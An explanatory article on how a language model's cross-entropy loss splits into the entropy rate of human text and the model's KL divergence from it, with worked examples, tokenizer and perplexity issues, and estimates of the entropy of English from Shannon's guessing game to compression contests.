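# Cross-entropy loss, human entropy rate and KL divergence in language models that imitate human text

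## What do cross-entropy loss, entropy rate and KL divergence measure?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing, a stage they call pretraining, and in that stage the program has a single task: to predict the next piece of text from everything before it. The score on this task is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the predictions improve. A model that has finished pretraining, and has not yet gone through the reinforcement learning or other later training that turns it into an assistant, goes by the name of base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well such a raw model compresses the information in text. (Kaplan is chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.)

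The loss depends partly on how unpredictable people's writing is, which training cannot change, and partly on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. In information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, entropy measures the unpredictability and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the probabilities are.

### Tokens, probabilities and surprise

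Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one.

Suppose only three words can follow "See you": "tomorrow", "later" and "soon". People write them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model ranks the words correctly but gives "tomorrow" too little probability.

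The human probabilities here are an idealisation, since nobody can look up the chance that a person will write "tomorrow". The idealisation goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treats a writer as a source that emits symbols one at a time, each with a probability that depends on the symbols before it. Shannon counted written English, German and Chinese among such sources, and he built imitations of English by hand. For one kind, he opened a book at random, noted a word, turned to another page, read until that word came up again, and copied down the word after it. One sample made this way begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Each word in it depends only on the word before, whereas a modern language model predicts each word from far more of the preceding text. From here on, p stands for the human source, meaning the distribution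 that the human text comes from, whether one speaker or a whole population produced it, and q stands for the model.

Next-token probabilities are enough to fix the probability of a whole text, because the probabilities of successive steps multiply:

q(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ given x₁) × … × q(xₙ given all earlier tokens)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of the text is their product, 0.01. For a page of prose this product is extremely small, so it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has zero surprise, and the surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the surprises of the three tokens are 0.693, 1.609 and 2.303, which add up to 4.605, or −ln 0.01.

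Natural logarithms give surprise in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

Entropy is the average surprise for an observer who knows the true probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The entropy of the three-word distribution is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.802 nats. It would be zero if one word were certain, and it would reach its maximum of ln 3, or 1.099 nats, if all three were equally likely.

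Shannon proved that, up to the choice of unit, this is the only formula that meets three requirements. The measure should vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and stay the same when one choice is split into two steps. The example meets the third requirement. The writer could first choose between "tomorrow" and something else, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. In the 30% of cases where the answer is something else, the writer then picks "later" or "soon" with probabilities two thirds and one third, which has an entropy of 0.637 nats. The total is 0.611 + 0.3 × 0.637 = 0.802 nats, the same as for a single choice among the three words.

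Cross-entropy is the average surprise when the text comes from p but the probabilities come from q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

With the model's probabilities, this is 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.887 nats, which is the model's loss on the human source. The loss is useful in practice because a developer can estimate it without knowing p, by running the model on human text it was not trained on and averaging the surprises. Entropy can't be estimated this way. *Information Theory and Distribution Modeling* (McAllester, 2017), a set of lecture notes, explains that sampling can measure a language model's cross-entropy but not the true entropy of language, for which the cross-entropy is only an upper bound.

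The KL divergence is the gap between them:

D(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.887 − 0.802 = 0.085 nats. "Tomorrow" contributes +0.236, "later" −0.081 and "soon" −0.069. The model's surprise is lower than the true probabilities would give on the two rarer words, but higher on the common one, whose contribution outweighs the other two. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so −D(p‖q) is at most ln Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x). Where p gives every word some probability, that sum is the sum of the model's probabilities, which is one, and ln 1 is zero. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

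In data compression, these quantities can be understood as code lengths. A good code uses few binary digits for likely messages and many for unlikely ones. The entropy is the shortest average length any code can achieve, and the cross-entropy is the average length of a code based on the model's probabilities. The reference page *Kullback Leibler Distance (KL)* describes the divergence as the expected extra length due to coding for the wrong distribution. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure for a different purpose, the statistical problem of discrimination, which means deciding which of two populations a sample came from. Deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text is a problem of this kind.

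Many writers call the divergence a distance, but it does not behave like one, because the direction matters. Swapping the two distributions in the example gives

D(q‖p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.092 nats,

against 0.085 the other way. This reverse divergence averages over text that the model writes, where the ordinary one averages over text that people write. The two can differ far more than that. Take a model that gives "tomorrow" 0.75, "later" 0.25 and "soon" nothing at all. Sooner or later a person writes "soon", the model's surprise is infinite, and so is D(p‖q). The reverse divergence is a mere 0.108 nats, because the model never writes the word it has wrong. Pretraining penalises a model for missing what people do write. It is much less direct in penalising the model for writing what people would not.

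### Sources with memory

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a single choice, such as a choice among three words. For a source that keeps producing text, the entropy rate is the average uncertainty per token given all earlier tokens, in the limit of long text. It can be much lower than the entropy of a single token taken alone, because earlier tokens can help predict the next one.

A three-letter toy source from Shannon's paper shows how much context can reduce uncertainty. The letter a is followed by b with probability one third and by c with probability two thirds, and b and c are always followed by a. A typical stretch is "abacacacab". Over a long text, a makes up half the letters, c a third and b a sixth. Knowing only these frequencies leaves 1.011 nats of uncertainty per letter. Also knowing the previous letter leaves no uncertainty half the time, after b or c, and 0.637 nats the other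 half, after a, so the entropy rate is 0.318 nats. Shannon proved that uncertainty about the next symbol never rises as the observer takes more of the preceding text into account, and that it converges to the entropy rate. One letter of context is enough to reach that rate for this source. Nobody knows how much context would be enough for English, and estimates of its entropy rate have long been disputed.

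These averages are well behaved if the source is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position in the text. The toy source is stationary if a coin flip decides whether the first letter is an a or one of the other two, but not if it always starts with a, because every odd position then holds an a. A source is ergodic if any sufficiently long sample has the same statistics as the whole source. Liu (2024) writes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, an essay on forecasting AI from the loss, that an ergodic speaker "has only one speech", meaning that all sufficiently long recordings turn out to be shifted versions of the same thing. Shannon contrasts this with a mixed source, in which chance picks one of several sources at the start, and that source then continues forever.

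Human writing does not strictly meet either condition. Vocabulary drifts over decades, and a library is a mixed source if we imagine each of its writers continuing forever, because even a million pages by one novelist would show that novelist's habits rather than the population's. The theory therefore applies to human text as an approximation, and always relative to a stated source.

### Perplexity and units

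Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token in nats. *zip2zip* (2025), a paper on tokenization, writes the same quantity as the probability of the whole text raised to the power −1/N, where N is the number of tokens. The short text above, with probability 0.01 and three tokens, has a perplexity of 4.64, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.64 equally likely tokens. In the three-word example, the model's perplexity is 2.43, and a perfect model's would be 2.23.

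Log-perplexity is another name for cross-entropy loss, and writers often shorten it to "perplexity". *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports log-perplexities on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these are in nats, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2.

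A model's loss depends heavily on the test text, so a reported loss means little unless the source of that text is named. In *Paloma*, a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that the same model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlapped with it in subject. They suggest that such gaps can come from how the collectors processed the files.

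Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's surprises add up to 338 nats over 900 characters of English. A tokenizer that averages 4.5 characters per token, the average Liu measured for the GPT-2 tokenizer on Wikipedia text, splits the passage into 200 tokens, so the loss is 1.69 nats per token. Now suppose a second model assigns the passage the same probability, but its tokenizer averages 3 characters per token and splits the passage into 300 tokens. Its loss is 1.13 nats per token, a third lower, although it predicts the text no better.

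The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text itself. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ 0.693)

Computers store text in bytes, and each character of plain English text takes one byte. Both models in the example score 0.54 bits per byte. Bytes are less suitable for comparisons across languages because scripts need different numbers of bytes for the same content, as *Apples to Apples* (2026) points out.

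Even within one language, bits per byte is not perfectly neutral. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested it on untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. These models have learned nothing and should score the same, yet on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. This happens because tokenizers are built from real text and turn common strings into single tokens, so giving every token the same probability still favours common text. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can give all untrained models the same score while also giving equal scores to equal predictions and the best score to the true distribution alone. Bits per byte meets the last two conditions but not the first. That is the right choice for judging how close a model comes to a human source, since closeness depends only on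 the model's predictions and not on how it came to make them.

This matters when comparing the losses that AI companies published in late 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a worry that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. He also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. Suleyman could compare that figure with OpenAI's only because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text.

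### A model that closes in on its source

The table extends the three-word example to a model that improves. The human probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the model's move towards them.

| Model's probabilities | Entropy of human source | Cross-entropy loss | Divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.802 | 1.099 | 0.297 | 3.00 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.802 | 0.887 | 0.085 | 2.43 |
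| 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.023 | 2.28 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0 | 2.23 |

As the divergence goes to zero, the loss falls only to the entropy, or to the entropy rate on long text. Progress also looks slower in the loss, which falls by 7% from the second row to the third while the divergence falls by nearly three quarters. With real text, a developer sees only the loss. Pachocki writes that OpenAI does not expect a loss of zero to be possible and does not know the inherent entropy of its data, so the published curves do not show how much of the remaining loss is divergence.

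It is not known how much KL divergence remains. It is also unclear whether, if the divergence were very small, a reader could still tell the model's text from a person's, whether that text would be as good, and whether the model could also do what people can do.

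## Why does the loss equal the entropy rate plus the divergence?

In the three-word example, the loss on a single choice equals the entropy plus the divergence. The same is true for a text of any length, because a text of n tokens is also a single choice, from the finite list of all texts of that length.

### The split for a whole text

Let x stand for a whole text of n tokens, p(x) for the probability that the human source produces it, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The model's surprise at the text is −ln q(x). Adding and subtracting ln p(x) changes nothing:

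−ln q(x) = −ln p(x) + [ln p(x) − ln q(x)] = −ln p(x) + ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Now average every term over the texts that people write. The left side becomes the cross-entropy, the first term on the right becomes Hₙ(p), the entropy of human texts of length n, and the second becomes their divergence Dₙ(p‖q). Dividing by n gives

loss per token = Hₙ(p)/n + Dₙ(p‖q)/n

The equality holds without any assumption about language or how the model works. If the model assigns zero probability to something people write, both sides are infinite.

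Only the divergence depends on the model, so when training lowers the loss, it lowers the divergence by the same amount. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a paper on predictors that fall slightly short of the ideal one, Li and Teng (2026) rely on the fact that a model's loss is within η of the lowest possible loss exactly when its divergence is at most η. The entropy also cancels when comparing two models on the same source. If one model's loss is 0.91 nats per token and another's is 0.80, the second model's divergence is 0.11 nats per token lower, up to sampling error.

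The entropy is the lowest loss any model can reach, because the divergence is never negative. The argument from Jensen's inequality carries over from words to texts, but a second proof is just as short and also gives a result about individual texts. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over human text gives

−Dₙ(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( q(x)/p(x) ) ≤ Σ p(x) ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 ) = Σ q(x) − 1 ≤ 0

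The sums are over the texts that people can write, and the model's probabilities for those texts add up to at most one. The divergence is zero only if q(x) = p(x) for every such text.

On a particular text, a model can still have a lower loss than the true probabilities, as the model in the three-word example did whenever somebody wrote "later", but it is very unlikely to have a much lower loss per token on a long text. The average of q(x)/p(x) over human text is at most one, so by Markov's inequality the chance that q(x) is at least e^(nε) times p(x) is at most e^(−nε). For a text of 1,000 tokens, the chance that a model's loss is lower by at least 0.01 nats per token is at most e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

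### Next-token divergences

Since p(x) and q(x) are both products of next-token probabilities, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per position. Averaging each term over human text gives the chain rule:

Dₙ(p‖q) = Σₜ average over human contexts x₁…xₜ₋₁ of D( p(next token given context) ‖ q(next token given context) )

The divergence per token is therefore the gap between the human and model next-token probabilities, averaged over contexts that people wrote. Contexts that include the model's own output affect only the reverse divergence.

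To illustrate the sum, suppose a model has learned Shannon's toy source imperfectly. After the letter a, it gives b a probability of 0.25 and c 0.75, while the true probabilities are one third and two thirds. After b or c, the next letter is always a, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.85 and divides the rest between b and c.

| Previous letter | Share of positions | Entropy | Divergence | Loss |
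|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | one half | 0.637 | 0.017 | 0.654 |
| b or c | one half | 0 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Average | | 0.318 | 0.090 | 0.408 |

Most of the divergence comes from positions where the source has no uncertainty but the model gives some probability to other tokens. The model's loss is also lowest at these positions, so the loss at a token is a poor guide to how wrong the model is there. In *The Kullback–Leibler Divergence Rate Between Markov Sources*, Rached, Alajaji and Campbell (2004) prove the general result for Markov chains, sources in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. The long-run divergence is the average next-token divergence across contexts, with each context weighted by how often it occurs.

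None of the terms is negative, so a good prediction in one place can't offset a bad one elsewhere. But the average doesn't show how the terms are spread. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token can mean a gap of 0.01 nats at every token, or a gap of 1 nat at one token in a hundred and none at the rest.

### From the average to one long text

The exact identity contains Hₙ(p)/n, the entropy per token of texts of length n, which approaches the entropy rate as n grows. It is higher for short texts because early tokens have little context and are harder to predict. If a coin flip decides how the toy source starts, its entropy per letter is 0.388 nats for texts of 10 letters, 0.325 for 100 and 0.319 for 1,000, while its entropy rate is 0.318. For the same reason, a benchmark of short documents has a higher minimum loss than one of books.

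For a stationary source, the entropy per token converges to the entropy rate. The uncertainty about the next token approaches that rate as the context grows, and *Entropy Rates and Asymptotic Equipartition*, a chapter of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, proves that the average uncertainty over all positions then approaches the same limit.

The quantities so far are averages over all the texts that people might write, but a developer has only one test set. The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem partly justifies using a single long text in place of the average. For a stationary and ergodic source with a finite vocabulary, the surprise per token of a single text under the true probabilities, −(1/n) ln p(x₁…xₙ), converges to the entropy rate with probability one. According to Gray's *The Entropy Ergodic Theorem*, Shannon proved a weaker form of convergence for Markov sources, McMillan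 extended it to all stationary ergodic sources, and Breiman strengthened it to convergence with probability one.

The difficulty lies in the growing context. The ergodic theorem says that the long-run average of a fixed function along the text equals its expected value, but the surprise of the thousandth token depends on 999 earlier ones and the surprise of the next on 1,000, so the function keeps changing. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *A Sandwich Proof of the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman Theorem*, get round this by trapping the surprise between two quantities that the ergodic theorem does cover:

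1. Replace the source with an approximation that remembers only the last k tokens. Its surprise per token on the text converges to a number hₖ. By the inequality about q(x)/p(x) above, the approximation cannot keep beating the true probabilities, so the true surprise per token ends up no higher than hₖ.
2. Imagine an observer who has also read an infinite stretch of the same text before the first token. This observer's surprise per token converges to a number h∞, and by the same inequality the true surprise ends up no lower than that.
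3. As k grows, hₖ falls to h∞. Both equal the entropy rate, so the true surprise per token must converge to it as well.

The loss, though, uses the model's probabilities. Algoet and Cover's paper also covers this case, in a generalization that Barron (1985), in *The Strong Ergodic Theorem for Densities*, had proved by another route. *Entropy Rates and Asymptotic Equipartition* states what follows for a model q:

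−(1/n) ln q(x₁…xₙ) → entropy rate + divergence rate, with probability one

The divergence rate is the limit of the divergence per token as the text grows longer. The source must again be stationary and ergodic. The model must give nonzero probability to every text the source can produce. It must also be a finite-order Markov chain with fixed rules, which means it predicts each token from a fixed number of preceding tokens and uses the same rules throughout the text.

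Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the basis for the research group Epoch's Direct Approach to forecasting, cite Algoet and Cover for this limit without mentioning the Markov condition. Without that condition, the limit may not exist. Kieffer (1973), in *A Counterexample to Perez's Generalization of the Shannon-McMillan Theorem*, refuted an earlier attempt at a broader theorem. *Two divergence-rate counterexamples* (1993), by Shields, takes a sequence of fair coin tosses as the source and constructs an ergodic model for which the divergence per toss approaches zero along some text lengths and grows without limit along others.

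Ordinary language models meet the condition. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that any model with a finite vocabulary and a fixed context window is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the sequences that fit in the window. Such models also give every token a nonzero probability. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 possible transitions in the chain. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to work out how long a test text must be. It also doesn't cover models that carry a running memory of everything they have read.

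Human text meets the conditions on the source only approximately. It falls short of ergodicity because a library is a mixture of sources that differ in topic as well as writer. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, points out that "bijection" will be frequent in a book on mathematics and "fossil" in one on palaeontology, however long the book is. Barnett and Besiroglu give a different reason, that a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back, but such long memory does not by itself break either condition.

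A modified form of the theorem holds without ergodicity. Every stationary source is a mixture of ergodic ones, and Algoet and Cover show that the limit still exists but depends on which member of the mixture produced the text. As the text gets longer, the loss converges to that member's entropy rate plus the model's divergence from it. The same model can therefore have different losses on test sets from different members, even if both sets are infinitely long. Another of their theorems, which requires a further technical condition, relaxes stationarity to include sources whose statistics converge only when averaged over positions. The toy source that always starts with "a" is an example.

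### A perfect replica still has a loss

As in the three-word example, a perfect replica of the human source has zero divergence, so its loss equals the entropy, or the entropy rate on long text. The loss does not fall to zero, because even a perfect replica can't predict with certainty what an unpredictable source will produce next. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of one half, so its loss is 0.693 nats per toss.

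Liu's essay on the Turing test, which explains the Direct Approach, gives the same identity and correctly describes the entropy rate as the lowest loss a model can reach. For a perfect replica, the divergence is zero and the loss equals the entropy rate, but a sentence below the equation swaps the loss and the divergence. The equation's entropy term also has a misprint, 1/ln Pr instead of ln(1/Pr). Neither error affects Liu's later results, which use the difference between the loss and the entropy rate.

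For texts of a fixed length, the converse also holds: a model with zero divergence is a perfect replica for texts of that length. The converse fails in the limit of long text. Shields's second counterexample is a model that differs from the coin-toss source even though its divergence per toss tends to zero. This can happen because a total divergence that stays finite, or grows more slowly than the text, tends to zero when divided by the number of tokens.

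### One speaker and a population

Much the same happens when a model imitates many people. Pretraining text comes from a vast number of writers, so a base model imitates a population, although any one document usually has a single author with their own habits.

Suppose the population has N speakers who are equally likely to be the author. Speaker i produces text x with probability pᵢ(x), and the population produces it with the average of these probabilities:

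p_pop(x) = ( p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p_N(x) ) / N

Let the model be exact, so that q = p_pop. Since none of the terms is negative, q(x) is at least pᵢ(x)/N for every speaker and every text. The ratio pᵢ(x)/q(x) is then at most N, and its logarithm is at most ln N. Averaging over the speaker's texts gives

Dₙ(pᵢ‖q) ≤ ln N, for every length n

For a million speakers, ln N is 13.8 nats, and for eight billion it is 22.8. This is the most the divergence can total over the whole text, however long. With a million speakers, the divergence per token is therefore at most 0.0138 nats over 1,000 tokens and 0.000138 over 100,000. The general bound, which doesn't require the speakers to be equally likely, is ln(1/w), where w is the speaker's share of the population (*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*).

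This is because the text gradually reveals which speaker wrote it. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, describes how a mixture like this predicts. It averages the speakers' next-token probabilities, weighting each speaker in proportion to the probability that speaker assigns to the text so far. Speakers whose habits fit the text therefore gain weight relative to the others.

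In a population of two, Ann and Bob write identically except that Ann chooses "whilst" over "while" nine times in ten and Bob one time in ten. Before the first such choice, the exact population model gives "whilst" a probability of 0.5. If "whilst" appears, the model's weight on Ann rises to 0.9 and its probability for "whilst" at the next choice rises to 0.82. After a second "whilst", that probability is 0.89, close to Ann's 0.9.

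The table gives the average divergence over everything Ann might write. The last two columns reverse the comparison, with a perfect replica of Ann as the model and the whole population as the source.

| Choices so far | Population model on Ann's text, total | Per choice | Replica of Ann on population's text, total | Per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 0.514 | 0.257 | 1.243 | 0.622 |
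| 5 | 0.663 | 0.133 | 3.731 | 0.746 |
| 10 | 0.691 | 0.069 | 8.098 | 0.810 |
| Long-text limit | 0.693 (ln 2) | 0 | no limit | 0.879 |

The divergence has no upper limit when the roles are reversed and the replica of Ann predicts the population's text. The population model always keeps some weight on Ann, but the replica keeps none on Bob. It never adapts when Bob is writing, so the divergence keeps growing with the choices he makes differently from Ann. If Bob used a single word that Ann never uses, the divergence would be infinite. A population model can therefore come to predict one person well after enough text, but even a perfect model of that person may predict the population badly. Text that the population model writes from scratch also need not resemble Ann's, since half the time it will write like Bob.

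The bound also answers the question of whose entropy sets the minimum loss. Apply the identity to each speaker in turn, with the exact population model as q, and average over the speakers:

Hₙ(population) = average of Hₙ(speaker) + average of Dₙ(speaker‖population)

The last term is at most ln N, so the population's entropy per token exceeds the speakers' average by at most (ln N)/n, which approaches zero as the text gets longer. Differences among speakers add uncertainty at the start of a document, where it is unclear who is speaking, but almost none later.

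All this assumes an exact model, and small errors can matter a great deal for rare speakers. Li and Teng study a model whose total divergence from the population is η, and show that its divergence from a speaker with share w is at most about 1.58 × (ln(1/w) + η/w). If η is 1 nat over a text of 1,000 tokens, or 0.001 nats per token, the second term for one speaker in a million is a million nats, so the bound is too large to be useful. Li and Teng prove that no essentially better bound is possible. In their worst case, one source always starts with an opening that is very rare in the population, and the model predicts perfectly until that opening appears, then guesses at random. This barely raises the population's average loss, because the opening almost never occurs. Averaged over speakers, the error adds only η to the divergence, so the average total divergence in this example is at most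 14.8 nats. A low loss on a large mixed test set is therefore evidence about typical writers, but only weak evidence about any particular unusual one.

The guarantee also covers only speakers who belong to the population. Ryabko shows that when the true source lies outside the set, every weighted mixture of the set's members can do worse than the best member by a constant amount per token, even though some other predictor would nearly match the best member. A real model's context window is a further limit, because once the opening pages have dropped out, the model can identify the author only from the text that remains.

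The number of speakers may not be finite in any useful sense, since texts also differ in their topics and the facts they take for granted. Dębowski models this with a source that has infinitely many yes-or-no questions, whose answers are set at random before the text begins and then stay fixed. Each statement picks a question at random, some far more often than others, and gives its answer. There are infinitely many possible sets of answers, so ln N is infinite. Yet a model of the whole population has an extra loss of only ln 2 nats the first time a question comes up, and none when it comes up again. The number of answers a reader can learn grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent below one (roughly one half in one version). The total divergence from a source with one particular set of answers therefore grows without stopping, but the divergence per token still tends to zero,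 more slowly than with a finite population. Dębowski suspects that natural language has this kind of growth, based on how the number of distinct word-like strings grows in Shakespeare's plays.

### Extra context changes the source

A byline identifies the author, whom the population model otherwise has to infer from the text. Text with a known author comes from a different source than text whose author is unknown, and its entropy is lower on average. If a million authors are equally likely, naming the author lowers the average entropy of the whole document by at most 13.8 nats. In general, context cannot lower the average entropy of a text by more than the context's own entropy. A topic label therefore lowers it only a little, whereas a long set of notes for the article could lower it a lot, and a full copy of the text would lower it to zero. These are averages, so a particular piece of context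 can still make a text harder to predict, for example by showing that the author is a surrealist poet.

How a given loss divides into entropy and divergence therefore depends on what the source's probabilities take into account. At the first choice between "while" and "whilst", the exact model of Ann and Bob has a loss of 0.693 nats. This is all entropy if the source's probabilities describe the population. The same loss consists of 0.325 nats of entropy and 0.368 nats of divergence if the probabilities describe the known author, whether Ann or Bob. So anyone who estimates the entropy of English must specify whose English it is and how much information the predictor already has.

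## How random is human text?

Nobody can compute the entropy rate of English from its definition, because that would require knowing the true probability of every next character after every possible stretch of text. Researchers instead measure how well a person or program predicts text and estimate the entropy rate from that. They usually report it in bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, one bit per character is about 3.1 nats per token.

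Frequency tables can measure the uncertainty of English text only over short strings. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) used 27 symbols, the letters and the space. The uncertainty is 4.03 bits per character based on single-symbol frequencies, 3.32 bits given one preceding character, and about 3.1 bits given two. There are about 200 trillion possible strings of ten symbols, far too many for anyone to tabulate how often each occurs.

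### Shannon's guessing game

English speakers already know a great deal about the language's statistics, and Shannon used that knowledge instead of tables. In his experiment, a reader sees a text up to some point and guesses the next character until the guess is right, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the reader was right on the first guess 79 times and needed more than five guesses only eight times.

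The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. Suppose an identical twin of the reader, who would always make the same guesses, receives only the list. At each position the twin makes the listed number of guesses, writes down the last one, and so recovers the text. The frequencies in the list therefore limit how large or small the text's entropy can be. If qᵢ is the share of characters that take i guesses, Shannon's bounds are

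Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy per character, given the context ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

If a reader needs one guess for 80% of characters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%, the upper bound on the text's entropy per character is the entropy of these four shares, 1.02 bits. This bound is exact if every position has four candidate letters with probabilities of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The same shares could also come from a text in which 70% of characters are certain, 10% have two equally likely candidates, and 20% have four. The entropy is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 bits, which is the lower bound. The number of guesses can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how sure the reader was.

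For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random passages of 15 letters from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary. In a further test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters and guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times out of 100.

| Preceding characters known | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
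| 0 | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The range that later authors usually quote, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, comes from the last row. In theory neither bound can rise as the context grows, so the jump between five and six characters is sampling error, and the last row comes from a sample just as small.

Apart from sampling error, the upper bound holds however badly the reader guesses. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal reader, who names the letters in order of their true probability. Liu gives a counterexample for other readers. A source strictly alternates between two symbols, so its entropy is zero. A reader who always names the wrong symbol first needs two guesses every time, so q₂ = 1 and the formula gives a lower bound of 2 bits. Shannon's subject surely guessed much better than that. Shannon's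 judgement that the slack in the formula more than made up for human errors is reasonable, but it rests on rough calculations rather than a proof.

Even with an ideal reader, 0.6 would be a lower bound only on the uncertainty that remains after 100 characters. Shannon thought structure across paragraphs and chapters might reduce the uncertainty further, in which case the entropy rate could be below 0.6.

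*Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* tries to narrow Shannon's range by having a simple letter-based language model play the game, to estimate where the entropy falls between the bounds. The paper considers it plausible that the entropy of natural language lies less than 0.6 of the way from the lower bound to the upper, which would put it below about 1.0 bit.

### Betting on the next letter

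Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets, because Shannon's bounds do not meet at the true entropy even with endless text, except for degenerate sources. Their subjects divided all their capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the right symbol paid back 27 times over. Someone who puts 60% on the right letter multiplies their capital by 16.2. In the long run the best strategy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities, so the bets reveal how sure the subject is. If a capital of 1 has grown to Sₙ after n characters, the estimate is

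log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ bits per character

The gambling estimate of entropy is the average of −log₂ of the fraction of their money that a person bets on each correct character, so it is a cross-entropy loss with a person in place of the model. It is an upper bound on the entropy rate, and it converges to that rate if the source is ergodic and the gambler knows the true probabilities.

*Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991) reports an experiment in which 12 subjects bet on 75 letters from the same Jefferson biography, giving an estimate of 1.34 bits per letter. At that rate, a subject's capital grows by a factor of about 10⁷⁷ over the 75 letters. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) gives 1.25 bits for the subjects betting as a committee. The agreement with Shannon's upper bound is encouraging, but 75 letters are so few that a single one can noticeably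 change a subject's average. If a subject stakes only a thousandth of the capital on the letter that comes next, that letter adds 0.13 bits to the average.

### Programs as predictors

Programs can predict far more text than people have the patience to. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) built a model that predicts each word from the two before it. They trained it on 583 million words from 18 sources, including news agencies, the Canadian parliament and Sherlock Holmes stories. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, nearly six million characters from 500 documents printed in 1961, and the loss was 1.75 bits per character. (Liu's essay mistakes this corpus for the training text.) The model also had to predict capitals, digits and punctuation, but capitalisation and spacing added only 0.06 bits. Most of the difference from the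 human results probably arises because the model uses only the two previous words, and Brown and colleagues expected people to predict better.

The divergence is never negative, so 1.75 bits is an upper bound on the entropy. The result of any other predictor or compression program is also an upper bound.

Two compression contests, the Hutter Prize and the Large Text Compression Benchmark, use the file enwik9. *STC* (2026), a paper on text compression, describes it as the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia in XML. Liu reports that by January 2024 the best entries had shrunk the file by factors of 8.88 and 9.35, which works out to 0.90 and 0.86 bits per character. These figures are well below the human ones, though XML markup such as timestamps makes the file different from ordinary prose.

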